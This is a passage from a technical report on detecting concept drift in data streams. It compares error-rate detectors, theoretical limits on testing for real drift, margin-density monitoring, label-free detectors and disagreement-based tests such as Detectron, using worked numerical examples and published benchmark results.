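An error-rate detector can't separate the effect of a change in inputs from that of a change in P(Y|X). The crop classifier's move to the wet district would set off DDM, although only the inputs changed. DDM can also miss a real concept change. In case (c) of the worked example, if the inputs also move to N(1.5,1), the predictions for 9% of inputs should change, but the error rate falls from about 22% to about 18%, which would not trigger DDM.

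### Real drift as dependence on time

In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) worked out how far errors can reveal real drift. They treat the time at which an example arrives as a random variable, T, and prove that a stream has no real drift exactly when

Y is independent of T given X.

In other words, once the input is known, the date does not help predict the label. This condition fails for the reader of property news. After she buys her flat, an article's topic is no longer enough to predict whether it is relevant to her, and it helps to know whether the article appeared before or after the purchase.

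Likewise, P(X) stays the same if and only if X is independent of T. A stream has neither kind of drift if and only if the pair (X, Y) is independent of T. Hinder and colleagues use "virtual" here for any change in P(X), and "virtual drift only" for the narrower sense this report has used so far.

To connect drift with classifiers, they compare the best single model for the whole stream with the best separate model for each period. A stream has model drift if the separate models achieve a lower average loss:

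average over t of min_h L_t(h) < min_h L(h),

where h ranges over the available models, L_t is the loss in period t and L is the loss on the whole stream. They proved that real drift and model drift coincide for two labels if the models output probabilities, the loss is the squared error (h(x) − y)², and the model class is rich enough to approximate any continuous function.

The average squared error is the squared distance between the model's output and the true probability, plus noise that no choice of model affects. A rich class contains a model for each period that brings the squared distance to zero, but the same model can do so in every period only if the true probability never changes.

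For example, suppose the probability of label 1 at some input is 0.9 in one period and 0.6 in the next, equally long period. Separate models output 0.9 and 0.6, with losses of 0.09 and 0.24, or 0.165 on average. The best single model outputs 0.75 and has a loss of 0.1875, and the gap between this and 0.165 shows the real drift. If the loss instead counts wrong labels, the best prediction is 1 in both periods and the gap disappears. The theorem therefore gives a way to detect changes in probabilities, including those that should not change any predicted label.

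### Two ways the best model can mislead

The theorem requires a very rich model class, but practical classes are limited. One measure of their richness is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For example, the threshold classifiers 1[x > θ] predict 1 above θ and 0 otherwise. They can give a single point either label. For two points, they can produce the labels 00, 01 and 11, from left to right, but not 10, so their VC dimension is 1.

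Hinder and colleagues proved that for any class of models with finite VC dimension d, judged by error rate, there are streams with real drift but no model drift. If the class contains more than 2^d models, there are also streams with model drift but no real drift. Neither result depends on label noise, because each input in these streams has only one possible label at any given time.

Model drift can occur without real drift even when the data contain only two distinct points. Suppose x = 1 always has label 1 and x = 2 always has label 0, and the classifier predicts 1 when x > θ. The first half of the stream contains only x = 1, and the second half only x = 2. Any θ below 1 classifies the first half perfectly, but the second half requires θ to be at least 2. A classifier with θ = 0.5 therefore makes no errors in the first half and misclassifies every example in the second, although neither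 point's label has changed.

DDM would raise an alarm here, and a reset would help, because the model needs a new threshold to handle x = 2. But the old labels would still be correct if x = 1 came back, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are obsolete. A classifier with two cut-offs could have learned both points. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives a two-dimensional version. The label is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign, and the stream covers the left half of the plane first, then the right. The best straight boundary is the horizontal axis in both halves, but the positive side changes from below the axis to above it, so the old linear model gets every new input wrong.

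An example of real drift without model drift needs a few more points. Suppose the inputs 1 to 6 are equally common, and their labels, in order, change from 100111 to 000110.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction with θ = 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two labels have changed, but θ = 3.5 is still the best threshold, and its error rate is still 1/6. The error has moved from x = 1 to x = 6. If the inputs arrive at random, the sequence of right and wrong predictions has the same distribution before and after the change, so no detector that uses only this sequence can find the drift, however much data it uses. Recording which inputs the classifier gets wrong would reveal the drift quickly.

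A counting argument proves that a stream can have real drift while its best model and error rate stay the same. Six points have 2⁶ = 64 possible labellings. Thresholds can produce only seven patterns of predictions on them, and the number of errors can take only seven values, from 0 to 6. That gives at most 49 combinations of best pattern and error count, so at least two labellings must share one, and a stream can switch between them without changing either. For a general class, the theorem guarantees such a pair on any set of more than 4(d + 1) points.

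These results show that the mismatches exist but do not show that they are common. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* also shows that an error alarm is a sound reason to retrain when the lowest loss that any available model can achieve has stayed the same. In that case, with enough data and a learning algorithm that approaches the best available model, retraining helps exactly when the old model's loss has risen.

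The condition fails in case (b), where the error rate rises although no better rule exists. It can also fail when the task gets easier. Suppose, in a variant of one of the paper's counterexamples, that four examples are equally common: x = −1 with label 0, x = 0 with label 0, x = 0 with label 1, and x = 1 with label 1. The threshold −0.5 gets a quarter of them wrong, and no threshold does better. Then the label-1 examples at x = 0 move to x = 0.5. The old threshold still gets a quarter wrong, so monitoring the error rate wouldn't detect the change, but a threshold of 0.25 would now make no errors. An operator can't tell from the old model's errors whether the condition holds, because that depends on how well a new model would do.

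### How the detectors performed when the drift was known

Hinder and colleagues then tested whether these problems matter in practice. They used seven synthetic datasets (AGRAWAL, MIXED, RandomRBF, RandomTree, SEA, Sine and STAGGER) and three recorded ones (Electricity, Forest Covertype and Nebraska Weather). They shuffled the recorded data to remove its natural drift. They then created two input distributions by dividing the input space with random decision trees, and two versions of P(Y|X) by switching labels. Combining them gave four distributions,

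D_ij(X,Y) = D_i(X) × D_j(Y|X), with i and j each 0 or 1.

A change in i alone is virtual drift, and a change in j alone is real drift.

The first experiment used a fixed model trained on 200 examples and ran it on 200 more from the same distribution, then 200 from a different one. It combined eight types of model with six detectors and counted an alarm as correct if it came within 125 examples after the change. Most combinations raised no alarms. ADWIN, EDDM and a detector called KSWIN did, but only KSWIN avoided an extremely high share of false alarms.

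The second experiment was closer to ordinary use, with models that kept learning and reset themselves after an alarm. Each stream had six blocks of 250 examples, which the researchers divided into halves for scoring. Of the twelve half-blocks, one followed a real drift combined with an input shift, four followed virtual drift and seven followed no change. Only an alarm after the real drift counted as correct. The score was

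F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed real drifts. A detector that raised an alarm in every half-block would score 2/13, or about 0.15. The table gives average scores over 200 runs for some of the combinations. Hoeffding trees are decision trees that grow as examples arrive, and bagging and boosting combine several models. HDDM is another error-rate detector, while ShapeDD monitors the data instead of a model's errors.

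| Learner and detector | Electricity | Weather | SEA | STAGGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged Hoeffding trees, HDDM | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Bagged nearest neighbours, DDM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Boosted Hoeffding trees, ADWIN | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Single rule learner, ADWIN | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Single rule learner, KSWIN | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| ShapeDD, without a learner | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

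On Electricity and Weather, most of the error-rate detectors in the table did little better than raising an alarm in every half-block would have. STAGGER, which has a few symbolic features and simple rules, was far easier. Hinder and colleagues describe it as particularly simple for all the stream learners. On SEA, the two combinations that were nearly perfect on STAGGER scored zero because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

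The low scores elsewhere came mainly from false alarms. On Electricity, DDM with bagged nearest neighbours raised an alarm in 96% of the half-blocks after real drift, but also in 90% of those after virtual drift and 77% of those with no change. ADWIN with boosted Hoeffding trees raised alarms more often with no change (56%) than after real drift (42%). Such alarms are almost useless as evidence of concept change. The ensembles fared worse partly because they contain several detectors, any of which can trigger an alarm. KSWIN with a single rule learner raised an alarm on Electricity in 84% of the half-blocks after real drift and 4% of those with no change.

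These numbers come from short streams with the kind of artificial drift that the same group later criticised as unrealistic. A learner trained on thousands of examples may have a steadier error rate and cause fewer false alarms. The experiment still shows that a detector can perform almost perfectly on one standard benchmark and fail completely on another.

### The cost of a false alarm

In a third experiment, Hinder and colleagues measured the harm from needless resets. They created streams of 1,000 examples without drift and reset three types of learner at fixed intervals of 25 to 1,000 examples. The more often they reset a learner, the lower its average accuracy. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 examples for nearly all the learners, so a learner reset by a false alarm in these streams would need roughly that many examples to recover.

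Needless resets may do less damage on recorded streams. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared classifiers with and without drift detectors on 11 such streams. On Electricity, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was 76.3% accurate without resets and 82.4% accurate with DDM. Restarting it every 60 examples, with no detector, gave 86.3%. Even repeating the last label gave 84.8%, because consecutive labels tend to be the same. DDM did better than the fixed schedule on a stream of insect data with abrupt changes, where accuracy was 53.6% without resets, 54.2% with the fixed schedule and 61.2% with DDM.

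Adaptive Random Forest, which uses drift detectors, was the most consistent classifier, but an online forest with no detector and an ordinary random forest periodically retrained on all past data came close. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than drift detection. They also argue that better accuracy with a detector doesn't prove that it found any drift, because frequent alarms also keep the model up to date.

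Part of the original case for DDM comes from the Electricity dataset, where the training window it selected gave an error rate of 10.4% for the final day. This matched the lowest error rate that Gama and colleagues found by exhaustive search over windows. They acknowledged that they didn't know whether or when drift occurred in this data. The result therefore shows that DDM selected a good training window, but doesn't establish that the relation between inputs and labels had changed.

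### The learner as a measuring instrument

DDM can be attached to any learner, and Gama and colleagues describe it as independent of the learning algorithm, but its effect varied widely in their tests. On the SINE1 stream, it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%, but a perceptron's only from 12.6% to 11.5%.

The benchmark by Iovine and colleagues treats the learner as the instrument through which a detector observes drift. They ran three detectors on a synthetic stream with gradual drift and scored each by

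MTR = (MTFA / MTD) × (1 − MDR),

where MTFA is the average number of examples between false alarms, MTD is the average delay before detection and MDR is the share of drifts missed. With naive Bayes as the learner, DDM scored highest, at 29.6. With a Hoeffding tree it scored lowest, at 1.1, against 40.4 for a detector called CUSUM. The average gap between DDM's false alarms had shrunk from about 238,000 examples to about 1,400. The stream and the detector were the same both times, so an alarm rate measured with one learner says little about another.

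Iovine and colleagues compared 10 drift detectors on 16 datasets. To make the comparison fair, they replaced the usual learners with a simple one of their own, which divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They tested the detectors with nine settings of this learner, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly and varied more across settings. Using a common learner isolates the differences between detectors, but an operator still has to test a detector with the model in use.

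Iovine and colleagues also hold that only a rise in errors calls for action and that improvements should not trigger alarms. This is a reasonable way to limit alarms, but it misses cases like the one above, where the error rate falls from 22% to 18% while some predictions become wrong.

### Finding the change first, then testing the labels

Hinder and colleagues recommend separating two tasks that error-rate detectors combine. The operator first looks for change points in the data, without using a model's errors, and then tests whether P(Y|X) differs before and after each one. The first task is solvable in general because it amounts to testing whether the data is independent of time, and some detectors become arbitrarily reliable at this for any distribution as the data grows. A detector that uses only inputs needs no labels, but it misses real drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. The operator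 has to monitor inputs and labels together in the first step to find that drift too.

ShapeDD's results support the first step. It raised alarms in at most 3% of the half-blocks without change and found the real drift in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. But the real drift in these streams always came with an input shift, which made it easier to find. ShapeDD can't tell real drift from virtual drift, so even perfect detection of all five changes would score only 0.33. It scored higher on STAGGER, at 0.49, because it missed nearly half of the virtual drifts. The experiment did not test the second step.

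Gradual drift complicates the first step because there is no single change point. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of an average that climbs steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the period in the middle gives halves with averages of roughly 2.5 and 7.5, but the average was 0 at the start and 10 at the end.

The second step has a deeper limit. A test has level α if it declares real drift with probability at most α whenever there is none, and its power is the probability that it declares real drift when there is some. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if the inputs are continuous and a test has level α for every possible distribution without real drift, its power is at most α against every real drift. At the 5% level, such a test detects real drift no more often than an alarm that ignores the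 data and goes off at random 5% of the time. Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers the comparison of two conditional distributions, and *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) states the result directly for that problem.

Some virtual drift is indistinguishable from real drift. Suppose the probability of label 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at every input on a certain date, which is real drift. In a second stream, the probability is always 0.2 if the twentieth decimal of x is even and 0.8 if it is odd, but only even digits occur before the date and only odd ones after it. This is virtual drift, because the inputs change but the label probability for each input stays the same. If a computer stores only ten decimals, the two streams produce the same data, so a test that rarely raises a false alarm on the second must also rarely detect the drift in the first.

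Tests for concept change usually assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. This makes testing possible by ruling out implausible cases, such as a label that depends on an input's twentieth decimal place. The assumption is unnecessary when inputs take only a limited number of values, because the operator can compare old and new labels at each value. In the six-point example, repeated observations at x = 1 and x = 6 would quickly reveal the change that did not appear in the error rate.

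Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution without real drift, the false-alarm rate will eventually be at most α, but no single sample size is enough for all such distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that for any test with this guarantee, there are dependent distributions against which its power stays arbitrarily close to α or below it, however much data arrives. This limit is less severe than the previous one, because Sutherland also constructed a test whose power approaches 1 whenever the dependence exceeds a chosen size. An operator who cares only about large real drifts can therefore expect to detect them eventually, but can't know in advance how much data this will take.

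Shah and Peters propose a practical test called the generalised covariance measure. Applied to drift, it fits one model that predicts the label from the input and another that predicts the period from the input, then checks whether their errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so a good model of the period can partly make up for a poor model of the label.

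The test relies on an average, so opposite changes can cancel out. It would detect case (c), where the probability of label 1 falls at every input. It would miss case (b) if the old and new periods are equally represented, because the probability falls to the right of zero and rises by the same amount to the left.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, argue that dependence hidden in the twentieth decimal place doesn't explain why popular tests so often fail on ordinary data. They studied a more flexible test based on kernels, which measure how similar data points are, and traced its false positives largely to errors in the fitted models. The test has good power only if the kernel for the conditioning variable, here the classifier's input, suits the data, but choosing that kernel for power tends to increase false positives.

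## Margin monitoring: watching inputs near the decision boundary

Error-rate detectors and tests of P(Y|X) need recent labels, which can be expensive, late or unobtainable. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that detects hate speech on Twitter, where users then posted about 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them would cost about $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people.

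A detector that compares only the inputs needs no labels, but it also raises an alarm when an irrelevant feature changes. Margin monitoring is a compromise that needs no labels to raise an alarm but ignores any shift that leaves the number of inputs near the learned boundary unchanged. It tracks these inputs because the classifier is least certain about them, while an input far from the boundary would have to move a long way before its prediction changed.

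### How far a representation can move

Many classifiers end in a linear layer. For two labels, this layer computes a score w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the representation of the input, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is positive and 0 if it is negative. When the representation moves by a vector δ, the score changes by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

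‖δ‖ < |w·φ(x) + b| / ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is the margin, the distance from the representation to the learned boundary. No larger bound is possible, because a slightly longer move straight towards the boundary would flip the prediction. A move in any other direction has to be longer to flip it, and a move parallel to the boundary never does.

With more than two classes, each class k has its own score, z_k = w_k·φ(x) + b_k, and the highest score wins. If class a is ahead, class b cannot overtake it while the representation moves by less than

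(z_a − z_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

The prediction stays the same as long as the input moves less than the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class a leads b by 2 points and c by 3, and the difference between weight vectors has length 1 for a and b and length 3 for a and c. The boundary with b is then 2 units away, but the boundary with c is only 1 unit away.

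These distances are in feature space. A small change to an image's pixels can move its representation far, which is how adversarial examples work.

The bound also limits how many predictions a shift can change. Suppose the classifier from the worked example, which predicts 1 when x > 0, takes its input from a sensor that starts to read 0.5 too high. If the correct readings follow N(0,1), 38% of them have a margin of 0.5 or less, so at most 38% of the predictions can change. Only 19% do, because only correct readings between −0.5 and 0 cross the boundary. If the objects being measured keep their labels, the fault can cause new errors only among that 19%.

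That last step needs the assumption about the labels. The bound contains only the model's weights and the representation, so an operator can use it to determine what the model will predict, but not whether the prediction is right.

### Three changes around a straight boundary

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, as they are when both features independently follow N(0,1). The label is 1 when x₁ > 0. The classifier has learned this rule exactly, so it makes no errors, and each input's margin is |x₁|.

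First, adding 3 to every x₂ moves all the inputs parallel to the boundary. A detector that compares input distributions would raise an alarm. But the margins, labels and predictions all stay the same, so a margin monitor correctly raises no alarm.

Halving every x₁ in the original inputs moves them towards the boundary and raises the share within 0.5 of it from 38% to 68%. A margin monitor would raise an alarm, although no label has changed and the classifier still makes no errors.

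Finally, suppose the inputs stay the same but the true boundary rotates by 30 degrees about the origin. The labels change in two 30-degree wedges that together contain one input in six, so the error rate rises from zero to 17%. Every margin is unchanged because neither the inputs nor the learned boundary has moved. Some of the errors are also far from the learned boundary. A misclassified input 3 units from the origin can have a margin of up to 1.5, and about a fifth of the errors have a margin above 0.5.

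A margin monitor can therefore raise an alarm when nothing is wrong and miss a real drift that makes a sixth of the predictions wrong. Its usefulness depends on how often each case occurs in practice.

### Margin density

Sethi and Kantardzic's detector, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), monitors the share of inputs that fall in the margin, a fixed zone around the learned boundary. For a linear SVM, the margin contains every input with |w·x + b| ≤ 1, which means every input within 1/‖w‖ of the boundary. For classifiers that have no such margin, such as decision trees, MD3 trains an ensemble in which each member uses a random subset of the features. It counts an input as inside the margin if the ensemble's average probabilities for the two labels differ by no more than 0.5.

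MD3 first uses cross-validation on the training data to find the expected margin density, the expected accuracy and the normal variation in each. After deployment, it updates a moving average with every unlabelled input:

MD_t = λ × MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × S_t,

where S_t is 1 if the input falls inside the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is slightly below 1. If the average strays from its expected value by more than a chosen number of standard deviations (two in the experiments), MD3 suspects drift and requests labels for the next batch. It retrains the classifier only if accuracy on that batch has dropped significantly. MD3 thus needs no labels to raise an alarm, but it does need them to confirm the drift and retrain.

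Sethi and Kantardzic write that MD3 can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" without labels. Their argument relies on redundancy in data with many features, where several groups of features can often each predict the label. A robust classifier spreads its weights across these groups. If drift alters one group but not the others, the groups indicate different labels, their contributions to the score cancel out, and the input falls near the boundary.

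This argument fails if the classifier relies on only a few features. Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 with a form of logistic regression that keeps as few features as possible. On a stream of phishing websites, MD3 detected no drift, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with no updates. The argument also fails if all the relevant features change together, as one of their two-dimensional tests shows. The table gives results for a linear SVM on five of these tests. The Hellinger distance measures how much the input distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

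| Change in the inputs | Change in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature drifts across the boundary | +0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| Shift away from the margin | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the margin | +0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| All features shift at once | +0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Inputs leave a crowded margin | +0.41 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

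The second and third rows show the advantage of margin density over comparing inputs. The two shifts are equally large, but only the one towards the margin causes errors, and only margin density distinguishes them. The last row shows why MD3 responds to a fall in density as well as a rise. In the fourth row, half of the predictions become wrong while the margin density hardly changes, because the misclassified inputs have moved well past the margin. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare and leave them to detectors that look for inputs in new regions.

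A fixed zone also makes MD3 less sensitive than detectors that monitor a classifier's average uncertainty. In a test with 20 features, 15 of them relevant, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted one more feature each time. Average uncertainty rose once a single relevant feature had shifted, while margin density responded after six and the error rate after seven. MD3 therefore gave no warning for changes that the ensemble could absorb, but did give one just before errors increased.

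One test of MD3 introduced a known drift into six standard real-world datasets by exchanging the values of certain features, for one class only, from the midpoint onwards. Exchanging the values of the most informative quarter of the features reduced accuracy sharply, for example from 83% to 56% on a set of bank records. MD3 detected the drift in all six datasets and raised one false alarm. Exchanging the values of the least informative quarter hardly affected accuracy. MD3 raised no alarms in this case, while HDDDM, a detector that compares the distributions of the features, raised 12.

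### Two detectors that aim to ignore virtual drift

*A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy and Low False Positives* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2023) introduced the Real-Drift Detector (RDD), which uses a decision tree to split the input space into leaves whose training examples mostly belong to one class. RDD discards leaves that have fewer than 20 examples or more than a fifth of their examples from another class. After deployment, it sorts the unlabelled inputs into the remaining leaves and tests whether the variance of each feature in a leaf has changed. A leaf counts as drifting if the test finds a change in at least 30% of the features. RDD raises an alarm if at least 30% of the leaves are drifting, with more weight given to purer leaves.

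RDD is based on the idea that harmful drift sends inputs into the wrong leaves, where they look different from the training examples. It assumes that the features are roughly normally distributed, although the variance test it uses, Levene's test, tolerates slight departures from normality. Because RDD tests only variances, it can miss a shift that moves all the inputs in a leaf by the same amount.

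The Gaussian Split Detector (GSD), from Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2024), in *Drift Detection*, goes further and is meant to find the new true boundary without labels. It assumes that there are two classes and that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class. From the labelled training data, it estimates the two bell curves for a feature, scales them by the share of each class, and places a boundary where they cross. After deployment, it fits two bell curves to the unlabelled values with expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for separating overlapping clusters, and finds where they cross. If the boundary has moved further than it did between the training data and a held-out validation set, the feature counts as drifting. GSD raises an alarm when enough of its splits, each based on one feature, are drifting.

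Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The curves cross at 0. If the upper class moves to a mean of 2, they cross at 0.5, and GSD can find the new crossing point without labels. It can also detect label shift. If the upper class shrinks to a fifth of the data, the crossing point moves to 0.69. But if the two classes change places, the unlabelled data looks the same and the curves still cross at 0, although the best prediction has changed for every input except 0. GSD relies on each cluster keeping its label, in addition to its stated assumption that the classes are normally distributed.

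To test both detectors, Fuccellaro and colleagues altered either the most or the least important quarter of the features, by shuffling them or adding noise with a mean of 1. RDD rarely raised a false alarm. Its false alarm rate was at most 10% on every dataset with shuffled features and at most 40% with added noise. It detected most of the real drifts on the recorded datasets but none on Forest Cover Type, where a random forest's accuracy had fallen from 85% to below 50%.

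GSD raised no false alarms on seven of eleven datasets and had a false alarm rate of 30% to 45% on the other four. It found every real drift on five of twelve datasets, but only 10% of them on a set of chess games and 20% on census records. QT-EWMA, which monitors the input distribution, found at least 90% of the real drifts on every dataset but also raised an alarm for at least 83% of the virtual ones. Fuccellaro and colleagues reasonably describe GSD as a compromise between false alarms and missed drifts.

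The detectors that Fuccellaro and colleagues tested learned to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. This is useful, but easier than finding a change in P(Y|X) without labels, which their tests do not show a detector can do. They define real drift as a change that affects the model's performance, and virtual drift as one that does not. By this definition, the crop classifier's move to the wet district would be real drift, although only the inputs changed. Every drift in their tests also altered the inputs, unlike the rotated boundary.

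Even that division was inconsistent across datasets, because they counted a drift as real only if the random forest's accuracy fell by more than the gap between its training and validation accuracy. This gap was 15 points on the Waveform dataset, so a 13-point fall there counted as virtual drift, and raising an alarm lowered a detector's score. On the Musk dataset, where the gap was only 2 points, a 4-point fall counted as real.

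### Confident errors after real drift

A classifier's confidence depends on where an input is relative to the learned boundary. Real drift can make that boundary wrong without moving any inputs, so the classifier makes new errors with the same high confidence as before. Parasteh and Sadaoui, in *A Probabilistic Approach for Detecting Real Concept Drift*, treat confident errors as the typical sign of real drift and argue that they can occur while P(X) stays the same. This is a strong objection to detectors that watch only the margin, and the rotated boundary illustrates it.

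Their own detector, PRDD, uses labels to find these errors. It counts a wrong prediction as evidence of drift only if the prediction's confidence exceeds a threshold, which adapts to the classifier's recent confidence. It raises an alarm when such errors make up more than 47% of the last 20 examples, or at least ten. This rule suits severe drift, but after the 30-degree rotation only three or four of every 20 predictions would be wrong, so PRDD would seldom raise an alarm.

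In *Concept Drift Detection Using the Distance to the Decision Boundary*, Laanen (2024) first planned a method closer to margin monitoring, which would compare correctly classified inputs' distances from the learned boundary before and after drift. He found that this wouldn't work when only the true boundary moves. One class loses correctly classified inputs near the learned boundary and the other gains some, so the combined distribution of distances hardly changes.

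Laanen measured how far misclassified inputs lay from the classifier's decision boundary. A well-trained classifier's errors usually lie close to its boundary, but once the true boundary has moved away, errors appear further out. The method requires the true label of every input, to identify the errors, and a neural network verifier, a program that can prove that no change to an input below a given size will alter the network's prediction. Laanen measured each misclassified input's distance by running the verifier repeatedly to find the largest such size.

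He tested the method on SEA, a synthetic stream in which the label depends on whether the sum of two features exceeds a threshold. When the threshold rose from 8 to 9, a statistical test on the distances detected the drift after 165 examples on average, while the same test on plain errors took 167. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first error more than 0.015 from the boundary, took 15. None of the three raised a false alarm.

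Laanen's streams contained no label noise, and he acknowledges that one mislabelled example far from the boundary would trigger the simple rule. Each distance also took about a minute to compute on SEA and nearly three minutes on a second stream, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for a prediction. For a linear output layer, the margin formula gives the distance in feature space almost instantly, but this is not the same as the distance in the original inputs.

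Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, use confidence in the true label, which is much cheaper to compute. Their prediction-uncertainty index for an example with input x and true label y is

u = 1 − f_y(x),

where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gave to y. If the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.9, u is 0.1. An error rate treats this example the same as one with a probability of 0.6, but the index separates them. It needs the true label of every example, like an ordinary error-rate detector.

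Their detector, PUDD, divides recent examples into an older and a newer window, trying every possible split between batches. It groups the correctly classified examples into bins by their value of u and puts all the errors into a separate bin. A chi-square test checks whether the proportion of examples in each bin differs between the two windows. PUDD raises an alarm if the smallest p-value over all the splits is below a threshold, such as 0.001. Lu and colleagues don't correct for testing many splits, so the overall false alarm rate can be higher than this threshold.

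They prove that two windows that fill the bins in identical proportions have identical error rates, but that the reverse is not always true. The index can therefore reveal some drifts that leave the error rate unchanged. The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that the index is proven "always to outperform" the error rate, because it doesn't cover false alarms or how much data a test needs when it spreads the examples over many bins.

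The index can also miss real drift. In the earlier six-point example, real drift moved the classifier's one error from x = 1 to x = 6. Suppose the classifier's confidence depends only on distance from its threshold of 3.5. Both points are 2.5 from the threshold, so they exchange values of u, and the distribution of the index stays the same. If the error had moved to x = 4 instead, the index would have changed even though the error rate stayed the same.

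Virtual drift can also change the index. When the inputs in the two-dimensional example move towards the boundary, the classifier becomes less confident about them, so u rises although every prediction remains correct. Lu and colleagues count any change in P(X,Y) as drift, so they treat this as a successful detection. For an operator who wants to know whether the labels have changed, an alarm from PUDD is weaker evidence than a rise in errors.

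Lu and colleagues judged PUDD by the accuracy of classifiers that retrained after its alarms. With continuously trained classifiers, PUDD ranked first in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors. This count takes the best of three versions of PUDD with different thresholds, which gives PUDD an advantage. With a neural network on the Electricity data, retraining on PUDD's alarms gave 74.9% accuracy, against 72.3% for the best older detector. With naive Bayes on airline data, it gave at most 53.6%, against 62.7% for EDDM. As with DDM, better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the detector found real drift.

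### When real drift also moves the inputs

Supporters of margin monitoring can reply that many real changes in P(Y|X) also shift the inputs. Spammers, for example, change their wording to get past a filter. Sethi and Kantardzic's argument about redundant features implies that the changed emails should land in the margin if they keep some of their old suspicious features.

Their results on four recorded security streams fit this reply. On a stream of emails, a spam filter was 57.5% accurate without updates and 90.6% accurate with a detector that used every label. The two versions of MD3 reached 87.3% and 89.2% with labels for 19% of the emails. Across the four streams, MD3 needed about 11% of the labels on average, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with every label.

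These results show that MD3 triggered labeling requests at useful times. They are weaker evidence of how often real drift moves inputs into or out of the margin, because nobody knows when P(Y|X) changed in these streams or by how much. In the six datasets with artificial drift, Sethi and Kantardzic created the drift by altering features, which guaranteed that the inputs would move.

MD3 asks for labels after an alarm, which helps the operator avoid needless retraining but doesn't help when drift raises no alarm. After the 30-degree rotation, the margin density would stay at its expected level, so MD3 would ask for no labels except by chance. An operator can reduce the risk of missing such drift by regularly labelling a small random sample from the whole stream, including inputs far from the boundary. In the rotation example, where the classifier made no errors beforehand, 17 random labels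 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. If the classifier had already been making some errors, the operator would need a larger sample to tell whether the error rate had risen.

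## Disagreement tests for harmful shift

Disagreement tests check how well the old data supports the learned boundary, whereas margin monitoring only counts the inputs near it. They search for a second model that is as accurate as the deployed one on old data but disagrees with it on new inputs. If such a model exists, the old labels can't show which model is right about the new inputs, so the shift may be harmful.

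In the crop example, the deployed classifier predicts "thrives" whenever soil moisture is above 0. A second classifier that predicts "thrives" only between 0 and 2 is slightly more accurate in the dry district. The two disagree on 2.3% of fields in the dry district and on half of the fields in the wet district. An operator could measure this increase without any labels from the wet district, and it would be a good reason to check the deployed rule.

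### Detectron

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned this idea into a test called Detectron. They assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed and call a shift harmful if the operator can no longer assume that the classifier generalises to the new inputs. This condition is weaker than requiring the error rate to rise.

The rival, g, is the same type of model as the deployed classifier, f. It learns from the original labelled data and also trains to contradict f on the new inputs. With two labels, it can simply learn the opposite of each of f's predictions. With N labels, Detectron uses a disagreement loss,

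−[1/(N − 1)] × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every label c except f(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to label c. The loss is lowest when g gives no probability to f's label and divides it equally among the others.

Accuracy on old data has to take priority, so Detectron gives each of the m new inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1) and each old example a weight of 1. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing with f on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than classifying one more old example correctly.

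A single rival may disagree with f on only some of the inputs, so Detectron trains several in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones all agreed with f. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which at least one rival disagrees with f. Even without a shift, a flexible model can usually disagree with f on some inputs, so Detectron repeats the procedure on unseen inputs from the old distribution and raises an alarm only if the rate on the new inputs is significantly higher.

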